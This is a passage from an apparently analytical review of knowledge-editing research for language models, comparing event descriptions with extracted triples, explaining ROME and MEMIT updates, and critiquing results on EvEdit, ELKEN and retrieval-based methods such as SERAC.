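| LLaMA2-13B | event | 79.6% | 7.6% | 12.8% |
| LLaMA2-7B | triple | 55.0% | 22.8% | 22.2% |
| Mistral-7B | triple | 64.8% | 35.0% | 0.2% |
| LLaMA2-13B | triple | 53.8% | 18.5% | 27.8% |

The model names follow the paper's appendix. The main text gives the 13B model's figures for event questions as those of the 7B model.

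The results for event questions are weak evidence for the theory, because the event description contains the answers to many of these questions. A model given only the triple has to guess when Yasuda discovered the piano, for example. The questions written from triples are a fairer test. On these, the advantage of events is much smaller, though all three models were still certain more often with the event than with the triple.

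Even the smaller advantage might not come from a clearer anchor. A description is longer than a triple and gives the model more information overall. The formula also uses the log probability of the whole answer, so short answers tend to score as more certain, and a model that can copy from a description may answer more briefly. A better comparison would add a sentence stating the anchor to the triple, such as "Tokyo is still in Japan", and compare the result with a description of similar length. Liu and colleagues mention choosing anchors by hand as an alternative but did not explore it.

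This measure also tracks confidence rather than accuracy, so a model that is sure Messi was born in the Netherlands would score well. The group did score the content of answers when comparing editing methods, including its own training method, Self-Edit, but that comparison doesn't show whether events help by fixing the anchor.

### How often invented edits collide with familiar facts

The choice of an anchor matters most when an edit contradicts something that many other beliefs depend on. Zheng and colleagues estimated how common such dependence is by counting the Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject of an edited fact and its old object. They found 120,340 such articles for the edit that moves the United Kingdom from Europe to Oceania, and 34,815 for a CounterFact edit that moves Mozambique from Africa to Antarctica.

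In MQuAKE-CF, the part of MQuAKE with invented edits, 38.43 per cent of the pairs appear together in at least 1,000 articles. The figure is 10.16 per cent for CounterFact and 0.39 per cent for Zheng and colleagues' ParallelEvents. In one ParallelEvents event, South Whittier, a community in Los Angeles County, becomes a city. Only 123 articles mention both places.

These counts measure how familiar a pair is and don't directly measure contradictions. Real events can also overturn familiar facts. Many articles mention both a country and its long-serving leader, but a model should in principle be able to handle the leader's resignation. Moving Mozambique to Antarctica is worse because no ordinary event could cause it, so it is hard to say what else would be true. EvEdit's GPT-3.5 filter should remove edits like this, so the CounterFact figure probably overstates the problem for EvEdit.

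Llama-3.1-8B's 17.86 per cent accuracy on questions related to such edits is also hard to interpret. The main text of Zheng and colleagues' paper attributes it to fine-tuning, but the appendix attributes it to putting the edit in the prompt. According to the appendix, each edited fact had 42 related questions. Scoring them requires an answer key based on the assumption that certain old beliefs stay fixed, so a model that gets a question wrong may simply have kept a different belief.

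### Degrees of belief instead of a fixed anchor

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) applies belief revision to language models more broadly and lists twelve open problems. Several of these problems support the case for editing with events. For example, the edit "Obama and Trudeau are compatriots" could make both men American, both Canadian, or both citizens of a third country. A report that Trudeau had become an American citizen would resolve most of this ambiguity. Hase and colleagues also object that an edit such as "the Space Needle is in London" comes with no source, evidence or surrounding conversation.

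An event description supplies some of this context but may not include a source. AGM theory has a similar limitation because it requires a person to accept any new information, though some later versions allow them to reject it. Editing tests usually don't distinguish updates a model should accept from false ones it should resist.

Hase and colleagues prefer a Bayesian standard, in which each belief has a probability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that before the edit there is a one-in-a-million chance that the tower is in a Japanese Tokyo and a one-in-a-billion chance that it is in a French Tokyo. Anyone who then learns for certain that the tower is in Tokyo should consider Japan a thousand times as likely as France. This standard doesn't require anyone to choose which old belief to hold fixed, but the answer depends on the earlier probabilities, which may differ between models.

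This seems to describe most real cases better than a strict choice of what to keep. For example, "Dutch citizens are born in the Netherlands" is usually true but has many exceptions, so it is reasonable to use it as evidence but not to hold it fixed. It is hard to find out what probabilities a model actually assigns, because its doubt can appear in its wording or in the probabilities of its answers, and the two may not agree.

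To have a known standard for judging edits, Hase and colleagues trained a language model from scratch on artificial sentences about entities from Wikidata. They built in dependencies between facts. For example, a person who studied at a school of architecture was more likely to be an architect. They fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences and used it to calculate what the language model's probabilities should be after each edit.

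The edited model's probabilities consistently differed from the correct ones. This may be because training on a fixed body of text never requires a model to revise its beliefs, so a few more steps of the same training may not make it revise them sensibly. The edits were single triples, so the experiment doesn't show whether event descriptions would bring the probabilities closer to the correct ones.

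## What is lost when an event is split into triples

The best-known editing methods accept only triples, so researchers testing them on events first split each event into several triples. Splitting can lose information, and these methods then do badly on events. The published results don't establish that the lost information causes the poor performance, partly because the same methods also have serious trouble with ordinary triples.

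### How ROME and MEMIT write a triple

A language model reads text as tokens (words or parts of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a block called an MLP, which ends by multiplying a list of numbers by a weight matrix, *W*. ROME treats this matrix as a lookup table: the list that goes in is the key, and the list that comes out is the value. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies ROME to a different type of model, sets out the procedure clearly. For the triple (Messi, member of, Inter Miami), it has three steps:

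1. Give the model the prompt "Messi plays for" and record the list that enters *W* at the last token of "Messi". This is the key, *k*.
2. Search for a value, *v*, that makes the model continue with "Inter Miami" when it replaces the matrix's usual output at that point. The search uses gradient descent, which improves a first guess in many small steps.
3. Add a change, Δ, to the matrix so that the key now produces the new value: (*W* + Δ)*k* = *v*.

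Many different changes would satisfy the third step. ROME uses

Δ = (*v* − *Wk*)(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*),

where *C* summarises the keys that ordinary text produces, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. Multiplying Δ by *k* leaves *v* − *Wk*, which is the difference between the new output and the old one.

*C* is meant to limit side effects. Suppose keys have only two numbers, (1, 0) for Messi and (0.6, 0.8) for another footballer. Without *C*, the edit shifts the other player's output by 0.6 times as much as Messi's, and the model may place that player at Inter Miami too. Including *C* steers the change away from directions that many other keys share.

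The choice of the last subject token is based on experiments. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), which introduced ROME, compared edits at different tokens and layers and found that they worked best at this token in the middle layers. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) describes the technique behind this choice, causal tracing, which scores each internal state by how much it contributes to the right answer. In that paper's two-layer toy model, the first layer scored higher.

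MEMIT writes many triples at once and spreads the change over several layers. It assumes that the old weights are the best fit to the old associations and looks for the best fit to the old and new ones together, as *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) explains. Let the columns of *K* be the keys of the new triples, and the columns of *R* the differences between the outputs we want and the outputs the old weights give. For a single layer, the solution is

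Δ = *RK*ᵀ(*C* + *KK*ᵀ)⁻¹.

Here *C* includes a factor that sets how strongly the method protects the old associations.

### Why these editors need one subject and one object

ROME needs a subject, where it reads the key, and an object, whose text is the target for its search. A sale has a buyer, a seller, a company sold, a price and a date, so someone has to choose one of these as the subject and another as the object. The rest must go into the wording of the prompt or into other triples, or be left out.

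The choice of subject matters because an edit works in one direction. According to *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced MEMIT, "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits. The first edit changes the output at "Tim Cook", and the second changes it at "Apple". An event with five participants has 20 directed pairs of participants.

Splitting an event into triples also causes a problem when several triples have the same subject. These models read from left to right, so the words after the subject can't affect the key. If four triples all begin with the same person's name, they all have the same key, and a matrix can give only one output for each key. ROME makes its edits one after another, so the last edit determines the output, and the earlier facts survive only if the search for the last value happens to preserve them. In MEMIT,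 if two triples share a key and require changes *r*₁ and *r*₂, the formula gives at best their average, (*r*₁ + *r*₂)/2.

One output can in principle support several facts, since later layers can extract different information from it depending on the question. But the search for each value uses only its own triple. The MEMIT paper tested batches that mixed two kinds of relation and found that performance stayed close to the average for the two kinds edited separately, so mixing relations seems harmless in itself. But those batches combined separate records from CounterFact rather than several facts from one event.

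### How researchers convert events

He et al. prompted GPT-4o to convert ELKEN's events into triples, and Ren et al. used the same prompt. According to the prompt, each triple should state a complete fact, "with no redundancy or dependency on other triples". The subject should be the main entity or actor, and the object should be as short as possible. If the event includes a place, time or role, GPT-4o should consider writing additional triples. Each resulting triple consists of a subject, the beginning of a sentence, and the words that should complete it.

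The prompt includes three worked examples:

| Event | Resulting edits |
|---|---|
| Serena Williams announces her retirement from professional tennis | Serena Williams retires from → professional tennis |
| Pete Townshend is pursuing a degree in philosophy at the Royal College of Art | Pete Townshend is pursuing the degree of → philosophy; Pete Townshend is studying at → the Royal College of Art |
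| Paul Wight founded NexGen Technologies in Bergen, appointing Martin Allen as CEO | Paul Wight founded → NexGen Technologies; The CEO of NexGen Technologies is → Martin Allen |

The third example leaves out Bergen, despite the instruction about places, and no longer shows that Wight appointed Allen. GPT-4o may well have imitated these omissions when it converted the real test events. The second example keeps every word of substance but loses the link between the degree and the college. If Townshend were also taking a course somewhere else, the two edits wouldn't show where he was studying philosophy.

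The ban on dependency between triples makes this kind of loss hard to avoid, since several triples are part of one event because they depend on each other. The ban is still sensible for an editor that handles each triple alone.

Liu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to produce three to six triples for each event in EvEdit, but many of these have more than three parts. One entry about the violinist Toko Yasuda has four: her name, "discovered", "her passion for playing the piano" and "in 2024". A diagram of the method shows this entry without the year. An example in the prompt has five parts. The paper doesn't explain what happened to the extra parts when the triples went into ROME. This matters because one test question is when Yasuda discovered her passion for the piano.

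Another question is which instrument she played until 2023. The answer, the violin, appears in the description but in none of the four published triples. According to the paper, GPT-3.5 derived the triples from the description, but in the appendix prompt it is told to write the triples first and then the paragraph, which would explain the mismatch. Either way, an editor given only the triples never receives this fact, so a wrong answer doesn't show a flaw in the editor.

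Both conversions also restate the event rather than list the facts it changes. "Serena Williams retires from professional tennis" adds a sentence about her, but the model still has to infer which of its old facts are now false. Many of ELKEN's questions require an old answer to become "unknown", and nothing in the extraction prompt would produce such an edit. Peng and colleagues' lists of consequences would supply the changed facts directly, but neither group used those lists as edits.

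### Three talks and a fourth

A better prompt could restore Bergen and the violin, but splitting an event into triples loses some information even when every pair of participants gets its own correct triple.

Suppose a lecture series includes three talks. Ana spoke in Oslo about water, Ana spoke in Cairo about a border dispute, and Ben spoke in Oslo about the border dispute. Each talk has three participants, counting the city and topic as well as the speaker, and therefore three pairs of participants. The last row of the table shows a fourth talk, which may or may not have taken place.

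| Talk | Speaker and city | Speaker and topic | City and topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Ana, Oslo, water) | Ana, Oslo | Ana, water | Oslo, water |
| (Ana, Cairo, border) | Ana, Cairo | Ana, border | Cairo, border |
| (Ben, Oslo, border) | Ben, Oslo | Ben, border | Oslo, border |
| (Ana, Oslo, border)? | Ana, Oslo: already in the first talk | Ana, border: already in the second | Oslo, border: already in the third |

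The three talks give nine pairs. The fourth adds no new ones, because each of its pairs already occurs in one of the others. The same set of pairs therefore describes two different histories, one with three talks and one with four. Anyone who has only the pairs must give the same answer in both cases to the question "Did Ana speak in Oslo about the border?", and that answer is wrong in one of them. Better reasoning cannot fix this, because the pairs do not record which talks took place.

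If we reassemble the talks by accepting every combination of speaker, city and topic whose three pairs all appear in the table, we get four talks, even if only three took place.

An editor therefore has nothing to add when the fourth talk is announced. All three of its triples are already true, and a model that knows them already gives the right objects, so the announcement would leave the model more or less unchanged. Cancelling the fourth talk is just as awkward, because deleting any of its pairs would damage the record of a talk that did happen.

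Splitting an event into triples loses information only when the participants recur in different combinations. If Ana had given only one talk, the pairs would describe it fully. So the problem should be small for a one-off event among obscure participants and larger for banks that often buy businesses from each other.

Wang (2025) makes a similar complaint about triples in *PropRAG*, a paper on retrieving text for language models. In one example, Alice, Bob and Charlie write a paper together, and Wang argues that the triples (Alice, co-authored, paper), (Bob, co-authored, paper) and (Charlie, co-authored, paper) lose the fact that they collaborated. This seems wrong if "paper" refers to one particular paper, because the triples then show that all three co-authored it. The example suggests that triples can avoid the loss by referring to the same particular thing.

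### Giving the event its own node

The paper in Wang's example connects its three authors. A talk can do the same if it has an entry of its own. Call the fourth talk T4 and write one triple for each role:

- (T4, speaker, Ana)
- (T4, city, Oslo)
- (T4, topic, border)

T4 is an event node. Three talks now take nine triples and four take twelve, so the two histories look different. To recover a talk, we collect all the triples that begin with its node. This works for any number of roles, and two participants can share a role, as the two companies in a merger do. Wang uses the same device for a company sale, where a node called TransactionX links the seller, the company sold, the buyer, the price and the date. He considers the device artificial and hard to search, and prefers to store whole sentences.

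Triples can therefore represent events without loss. The loss comes from linking the participants directly to each other and then treating each link as a separate fact. Ren and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and He and colleagues all convert events this way, so their results concern only this method.

An event node solves the problem for a database, but a language model was never trained on the node T4. ROME's formula works for any string of tokens, so an editor could still make the model complete "The speaker at T4 was" with "Ana". The extraction prompt already has an unfamiliar name as a subject, NexGen Technologies, which is a company that the event creates. Writing facts about a new name is therefore possible, but it is difficult to get the model to use them.

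People will ask questions like "Who spoke in Oslo about the border?", which don't mention T4 and so don't produce the key where the new information is stored. To get from Ana to T4, the model would need edits in the opposite direction, such as (Ana, gave, T4). But Ana gave three talks, and the edits for all three would compete to set the output at her name. The model would then have to find the one talk linked to Ana, Oslo and the border. This seems unlikely to work, since MQuAKE showed that models edited with ROME do poorly on questions that combine just two facts.

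The three role triples also share a key because they all begin with T4, so one output again has to serve several facts.

A descriptive name might work better than a code. If the subject is "Ana's Oslo talk on the border", its tokens already connect the node to its participants, and the editor only has to add details such as the date. Many important events get names like this. But the more the name describes, the closer the edit comes to using a text description of the event. None of the three conversion studies tried either kind of node. The networks of facts in Zheng and colleagues' ParallelEvents are centred on events, but that work doesn't split a node's triples among separate ROME edits.

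### Triple editors on EvEdit

Liu and colleagues edited LLaMA2-7B-chat with the locate-then-edit methods ROME, MEMIT and PMET, a later method related to MEMIT. They also tested GRACE, which leaves the weights unchanged and stores replacement internal states in a codebook for use when a similar state occurs. All four methods received the triples. The automatic evaluator UniEval then scored the model's text from 0 to 1 for consistency with the right answer and for naturalness (fluency).

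The table gives the results after one event. "Completion" means the model had to finish a sentence, and "undecided" covers the completion items whose correct answer is "I don't know".

| Method | Consistency, completion | Consistency, questions | Consistency, undecided | Naturalness, completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.324 | 0.347 | 0.347 | 0.894 |
| ROME | 0.331 | 0.344 | 0.262 | 0.671 |
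| MEMIT | 0.334 | 0.342 | 0.277 | 0.629 |
| PMET | 0.346 | 0.350 | 0.319 | 0.840 |
| GRACE, better setting | 0.436 | 0.441 | 0.320 | 0.702 |

ROME, MEMIT and PMET barely improved on the unedited model at completing sentences, and ROME and MEMIT did slightly worse than it on questions. These differences are too small to mean much, because each single-event score is an average over only 20 events. The unedited model already scored 0.324 on completion, so the editing methods should be measured from that score rather than from zero. With the event description in its prompt, it scored 0.726. ROME closed about 2 per cent of the gap between those two scores, PMET 5 per cent and GRACE 28 per cent.

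The harm is much clearer than the benefit. Naturalness fell from 0.894 to 0.671 with ROME and to 0.629 with MEMIT. All four methods made the model worse on undecided items. After an edit about a band moving from Birmingham to Philadelphia, the model edited with ROME repeated "UK-based Birmingham" 38 times. When asked about Yasuda, the model edited with PMET said she was a fictional character.

GRACE's advantage depends on a threshold for how similar an internal state must be to a stored one before the stored one replaces it. At the other threshold Liu and colleagues tried, its completion score was only 0.337. Even at the better threshold, GRACE's answers can mislead. Its answer about Yasuda described her as a professional pianist, which fits the event, but said she started the piano at six.

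### Triple editors on ELKEN

He and colleagues tested more methods on ELKEN's factual questions. They report portability, which here is accuracy on questions about the event's consequences, and locality, which is evidently accuracy on questions the event doesn't affect. If locality were the share of unchanged answers, the unedited model would score 100%, but it scores 43.75% or 56.73%.

The table shows the results of editing one event at a time. RECT and AlphaEdit are locate-then-edit methods with extra limits on how much the weights can change.

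| Method | Form of the edit | Llama-2-7B: consequences | Llama-2-7B: unaffected | Llama-3.1-8B: consequences | Llama-3.1-8B: unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | none | 5.92 | 43.75 | 7.08 | 56.73 |
| ROME | triples | 2.41 | 19.45 | 17.38 | 23.39 |
| MEMIT | triples | 3.03 | 14.34 | not reported | not reported |
| PMET | triples | 2.41 | 31.67 | not reported | not reported |
| RECT | triples | 7.69 | 19.83 | 18.45 | 26.55 |
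| AlphaEdit | triples | not reported | not reported | 14.60 | 40.61 |
| GRACE | whole text | 2.34 | 34.41 | 6.43 | 54.59 |
| In-context editing | whole text | 38.41 | 53.48 | 46.20 | 66.30 |

On Llama-2-7B, ROME, MEMIT and PMET left the model worse at answering questions about the event's consequences than before editing. On Llama-3.1-8B, ROME raised accuracy by about ten percentage points, but the model lost more than half of its correct answers to questions the event didn't affect.

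When He and colleagues applied the events one after another, Llama-3.1-8B scored zero with both ROME and RECT on questions about the events' consequences and on unaffected questions. With AlphaEdit, it scored 14.22 per cent on consequences and 19.96 per cent on unaffected questions.

All four of that paper's authors also worked on Ren and colleagues' 2026 paper, which reports identical numbers for every method in both papers. The later paper leaves out MEMIT, PMET and in-context editing. The two papers therefore count as one set of results, which nobody seems to have replicated independently.

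### Lost structure or weak editors

On questions about the consequences of an edit, AlphaEdit did slightly better with events than with single facts. Editing raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 7.08 to 14.22 per cent on ELKEN, which tests events, and from 3.68 to 8.56 per cent on ZsRE, which tests single facts. He and colleagues note that AlphaEdit does well on single facts and much worse on events, and Ren and colleagues repeat the point. He and colleagues blame the poor event scores on the editors' limited ability to capture relationships between entities. But this compares different kinds of question. The edited model's high score on ZsRE, 69.49 per cent, is for the prompts that carried the edits, and ELKEN has only questions about consequences.

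Other comparisons give the opposite result. For example, with single ROME edits to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason before answering, accuracy on consequences rose by 13.6 points on ZsRE and only 3.9 on ELKEN. The two test sets contain different questions, so neither comparison shows much about events themselves. They do show that these editors have trouble with consequences even when the edit was a triple from the start.

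The number of edits is another problem. Ren and colleagues recorded how often Llama-3.1-8B gave the new answer as they added more of ZsRE's ordinary triples:

| Method | 1 edit | 10 edits | 20 edits | 50 edits | 500 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 80% | 73% | 43% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| MEMIT | 79% | 74% | 73% | 75% | 71% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 83% | 83% | 83% | 83% | 80% | 74% |

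Ten EvEdit events amount to between 30 and 60 triples, and ROME stops working at about that many edits for any kind of fact. A failure after ten events is therefore not evidence of a problem specific to events. A failure after a single event is better evidence, because ROME can usually handle a few unrelated triples, at least on this model. The shared key might explain such a failure, since all of Yasuda's triples begin with her name, but nobody has tested this.

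Ren and colleagues also propose a reason why changing weights does damage regardless of the edit's content. A model's internal states vary widely in some directions and hardly at all in others, so a change of a given size is relatively much larger in the directions that vary little. They measure this relative size as *R* = √*n*|*c*|/*σ*, where *c* is the change in a direction and *σ*/√*n* is the typical size of the states in that direction across *n* samples. After one edit to Llama-3.1-8B with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit, *R* was above 1 in more than 99.9 per cent of directions in the layers they examined.

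This mechanism is plausible, but the measurements are odd. At layer 5 the average *R* is 339 for all three editors, which suggests that *R* partly reflects something other than the edit. Ren and colleagues also found that *R* was higher when ROME and MEMIT performed worse. But both *R* and the errors grow as edits accumulate, so we would expect them to correlate even if neither caused the other.

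None of these studies keeps the editor the same and changes only the form of the edit, which would be necessary to separate the effect of lost structure from that of weak editors. In He and colleagues' tests, the methods that change weights received triples, while GRACE, in-context editing and a retrieval method called selective contextual reasoning received the whole text. The better scores of in-context editing and selective contextual reasoning could come from the text, from leaving the weights alone, or from both.

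Two results suggest that the choice of editor matters more than whether the event is split into triples. On ELKEN, GRACE received the whole text and still did no better on consequences than the unedited Llama models. On ZsRE it had reproduced about half of the edits in Llama-2-7B but answered fewer than 1 per cent of rewordings correctly, so it seems to work for little beyond the exact prompt it stored. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on 100 whole descriptions. Its consistency rose from 0.320 to 0.340 on completion but fell from 0.356 to 0.322 on questions.

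Liu and colleagues' confidence test comes closest to a direct comparison, since it gave both forms of the edit to the same unedited model. But it measured the model's certainty rather than its accuracy, and the two forms didn't contain the same information.

A proper test would take little work, because in-context editing accepts any text. One could give the same model the event description, the extracted triples, or triples built around an event node, and ask the same questions each time. If the model did nearly as well with the extracted triples as with the description, the low scores of ROME and MEMIT would be due to the editing methods. If it did much worse, the conversion to triples would be the problem, and the results with event-node triples would show whether the missing links or the missing details were responsible.

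I suspect existing benchmarks would show little effect from the missing links. ELKEN's factual questions come from Wikidata triples, and each has a single object as its answer, such as the city where Nikki Haley works, so direct links between pairs are usually enough to answer them. Detecting the loss in the three-talks example would require questions about which participants belonged to the same event, such as whether Ana spoke about the border in Oslo.

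## Giving the model the event as text when a question is asked

The simplest way to avoid splitting an event into triples is to put its whole description in the prompt when someone asks a question, which keeps the participants, date and place together. The model still has to work out what follows from the description, and in real use a program has to find the right description first.

### The event in the prompt

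An in-context editing prompt contains an instruction, the event description and the question. For ELKEN's factual questions, Peng and colleagues instruct the model to assume the event has happened and answer from the event and its own knowledge.

In the merger example, the model can get B's new owner, A, from the announcement, but it still has to recall that A's head office is in Canada.

Some researchers add worked examples to show the model which answers an edit should change. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) illustrates this with an edit that changes Brazil's official language to Spanish. One example states the new fact, another rewords it, and a third shows that the official language of Canada is still English. The paper's method chooses examples separately for each question, because a large fixed set can distract the model.

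The edits in this line of work are still single triples, as in *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Writing such examples for an event would be harder, because the writer must work out which facts the event changes before showing which ones stay the same.

In tests of in-context editing, researchers supply the right event with every question, including questions that the event doesn't affect. The method therefore never has to find the event, but the added text can still change answers that should stay the same. For example, a model asked when B was founded might give the year of the sale because that is the only date in the prompt.

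### Finding the right event

Retrieval removes the assumption that somebody already knows which event matters. It has three steps:

1. Store the text of every event.
2. When a question arrives, score each stored text by how well it matches the question.
3. Put the best match in the prompt along with the question.

Peng and colleagues tested two ways of scoring. For sparse retrieval, they used a formula called BM25, which scores texts by the words they share and gives rare words more weight. For dense retrieval, they used a model called E5, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that the lists can be compared. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so "Who runs B?" can match a report about B's chief executive even though they share few words.

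Both kinds of retrieval can fail when the question doesn't name any participant in the event text. ELKEN's election events name only the winner and the country, but some of the questions are about the outgoing leader. If Nikki Haley wins the presidency, a question about where her predecessor works may mention neither Haley nor the United States. BM25 then has few shared words to match. E5 is more likely to retrieve the event, because a president's name is close in meaning to a report about a presidential election.

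Questions about B's subsidiary, D, are harder. The question "Which company ultimately owns D?" shares no names with the announcement, so a single search on its wording will probably miss the announcement. Only someone who knows that D belongs to B would think to look for news about B.

Plain retrieval returns the closest text even when no stored event is relevant. The store may also contain both an old and a new report on the same matter. *ViAdminShift* cites research in which models often gave the answer they had learned in training when the prompt contained evidence both for and against it.

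### SERAC and its scope classifier

Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, proposed a method called SERAC that first checks whether any stored edit is relevant. It has a memory of edits, a scope classifier and a counterfactual model, which answers questions on the assumption that an edit is true. The classifier estimates the probability *g*(*e*, *x*) that question *x* is in the scope of edit *e*. Let *e*\* be the stored edit with the highest probability, *f* the original model and *h* the counterfactual model. SERAC's answer is then

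- *f*(*x*) if *g*(*e*\*, *x*) < 0.5;
- *h*(*e*\*, *x*) if *g*(*e*\*, *x*) ≥ 0.5.

In the original design, *h* is a small, separately trained network, so SERAC works even when the model's weights are inaccessible. Peng and colleagues used the model under test for both *f* and *h*, so in their experiments SERAC amounts to retrieval with a check on whether to use what was retrieved.

The classifier learns from pairs of edits and questions labelled as in or out of scope. Mitchell and colleagues included difficult pairs. For example, if the edit is that Boris Johnson is the British prime minister, "True or false: Theresa May is the UK PM" is in scope, although it doesn't mention Johnson. If the edit is about what type of vessel the USS Lawrence was, the same question about the USS Sumner is out of scope, although the wording is almost identical.

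An event makes this sorting harder, because some questions about a participant are in scope and others are not. For an acquisition of B, "Who owns B?" is in scope but "When was B founded?" is not. A classifier could learn this distinction for acquisitions from enough examples, but ELKEN tests it on types of event that were absent from its training data. Peng and colleagues' classifier was 69.1 per cent accurate on the factual questions.

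### Selective contextual reasoning

He, Song and Sun (2025), in *Knowledge Updating?*, give the job of checking relevance to the language model itself. They argue that nobody can collect all the consequences of a change in advance. Someone who records a new American president, for example, is unlikely to record which school the president's grandchild attends. Their method, selective contextual reasoning, has three steps:

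1. A dense retriever finds the stored texts closest to the question.
2. The model picks the text that best matches the question, or replies that none is relevant.
3. If it picked a text, the model answers with that text in the prompt. Otherwise it answers from the question alone.

None of this requires training. He, Song and Sun object that methods like SERAC need to retrain their classifiers as the memory grows. The objection seems too strong, because SERAC's classifier judges each edit-question pair separately. Adding another edit of a familiar kind shouldn't require retraining, although a new kind of event might.

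The second step can discard an event that changes the answer. In the prompt that He and colleagues published, the model should return "no relevant fact" if "the question cannot be answered with the facts". The merger announcement doesn't name B's next chief executive, so a model that follows the instruction literally will discard it, answer from memory and name the person who has just left. The model might also discard the announcement when asked about the parent company's country, since the text doesn't mention Canada. A better prompt would have the model check whether the text could make the old answer false.

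The method also gives the model only one text per question. If separate reports covered the sale and the resignation, a question about who runs A's newest subsidiary would need both reports.

Giving the model the event as text worked far better on ELKEN than changing its weights. With one event stored, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on questions about consequences rose from 7.08 to 43.64 per cent, close to the 46.20 per cent it reached when the researchers supplied the right event. Its accuracy on unaffected questions fell from 56.73 to 52.64 per cent.

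Two details suggest that the wording of the prompts affects these scores a lot. After He and colleagues stored all the events, accuracy on consequences rose further, to 53.04 per cent, although a larger store should make the right event harder to find. The model has to accept or reject a single stored text but picks the best of several, so it may reject fewer relevant texts when the store is larger. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, selective contextual reasoning scored 51.45 per cent and in-context editing only 40.16, even though in-context editing always had the right event. The prompt for selective contextual reasoning advises the model to think about how the question relates to the fact, which might account for the difference.

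The main drawback is slower answers. Ren and colleagues found that storing a text takes much less time than changing weights, but each question then requires a search and a longer prompt.

### ELKEN's factual results in early 2024

Peng and colleagues queried the commercial models between December 2023 and February 2024. Much stronger models have replaced all of them, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 did best on the factual questions:

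| Method, with GPT-4 | Questions answered correctly | Edits with every question correct | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse retrieval | 64.7% | 34.2% | 56.6% |
| Dense retrieval | 68.7% | 36.5% | 56.1% |
| SERAC | 31.4% | 9.7% | 80.6% |
| In-context editing | 73.5% | 39.0% | 56.9% |

With in-context editing, the other five models answered between 49.9 per cent (GPT-J) and 65.6 per cent (Gemini Pro) of questions correctly.

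Retrieving the right event was a smaller problem than answering correctly from it. GPT-4 scored less than five percentage points lower with dense retrieval than when it was given the right event, but even with the right event it got more than a quarter of the questions wrong. Retrieval is probably easier on ELKEN than in practice, because most ELKEN questions are about people and organisations that the event text names.

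Accuracy is lower at the edit level than at the question level mostly because the model must answer every question about an event correctly. If it has an independent 73.5 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, it gets all the answers right for about 40 per cent of events with three questions and 29 per cent of events with four. ELKEN has between three and four factual questions per event, so GPT-4's score of 39.0 per cent is roughly what we would expect and doesn't show any special difficulty in keeping answers consistent. A model can answer individual questions fairly reliably and still leave most events only partly updated.

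Locality is harder to interpret because Peng and colleagues count an answer as unchanged only if it matches the earlier one exactly, so "USA" and "United States" would count as different. GPT-4's locality score of 56.9 per cent therefore doesn't mean that the event text made 43 per cent of its answers to unaffected questions wrong. In He and colleagues' tests, which scored answers on correctness, not wording, supplying the event raised both Llama models' accuracy on unaffected questions by about ten points. Those were different models, but the result suggests that many of the changes on ELKEN were harmless.

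SERAC's locality is higher because it often doesn't give the model the event. We can estimate how often it does by assuming that GPT-4 scores as well as it does with in-context editing (73.5 per cent) when SERAC supplies the event, and always fails otherwise. GPT-4's score of 31.4 per cent with SERAC would then mean that SERAC supplied the event for about 43 per cent of the in-scope questions (31.4/73.5). The same calculation gives between 41 and 48 per cent for all six models, as we would expect if the classifier was responsible.

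A similar calculation from GPT-4's locality scores suggests that SERAC also supplied an event for about 45 per cent of the out-of-scope questions. If both estimates were right, the classifier would have been no better than chance, which conflicts with its reported accuracy. Some of the lost locality must have another cause, such as GPT-4 giving the same answer in different words. Still, SERAC's high locality seems to come largely from not intervening, and there is little evidence that it could identify which questions an event affects. Peng and colleagues cite earlier tests in which SERAC was almost perfectly reliable on single triples.

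### Unknown answers and background knowledge

Peng and colleagues also broke down the in-context results by the kind of answer required. The table's last column shows how often each model recalled the necessary background fact when asked for it directly.

| Model | Answer is a name | Answer is "unknown" | No background needed | Background needed | Background fact recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
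| GPT-J | 63.9% | 28.2% | 55.6% | 44.0% | 43.5% |
| TULU 2 | 76.5% | 44.2% | 65.9% | 59.9% | 73.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 73.8% | 50.1% | 69.1% | 49.8% | 61.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.0% | 67.8% | 76.0% | 23.3% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4 | 79.9% | 63.6% | 79.5% | 62.0% | 95.7% |
| Gemini Pro | 73.2% | 54.0% | 70.5% | 52.7% | 84.5% |

Most models had trouble giving up an old answer when the event didn't provide a new one. GPT-J was by far the worst, scoring 28.2 per cent, and Peng and colleagues suggest that the other models benefited from training to follow instructions. This is plausible, since GPT-J did slightly better than GPT-3.5 on questions with a named answer, so general weakness doesn't explain its low score. But GPT-J is only one model, and it is older than the others.

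GPT-3.5 probably scored high on "unknown" because it tends to give that reply in general. It did by far the worst on questions that need background knowledge, although it could recall 82.2 per cent of the facts involved. A model that replies "unknown" whenever the answer isn't in the text would show this pattern.

Missing knowledge doesn't explain GPT-4's errors either. If recalling the background fact were the only extra difficulty, GPT-4 should have answered about 76 per cent of these questions correctly (95.7 per cent of 79.5), but it answered only 62.0 per cent correctly. Peng and colleagues conclude that models fail to identify that the event affects the question when the link between them takes more than one step.

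I think this is mostly right, with two reservations. GPT-J correctly answered slightly more of these questions than it had background facts for, so either some correct answers must be guesses or the recall test is stricter than the questions. Some of ELKEN's expected answers are also debatable, such as the city where a transferred footballer lives.

### Many events in one prompt

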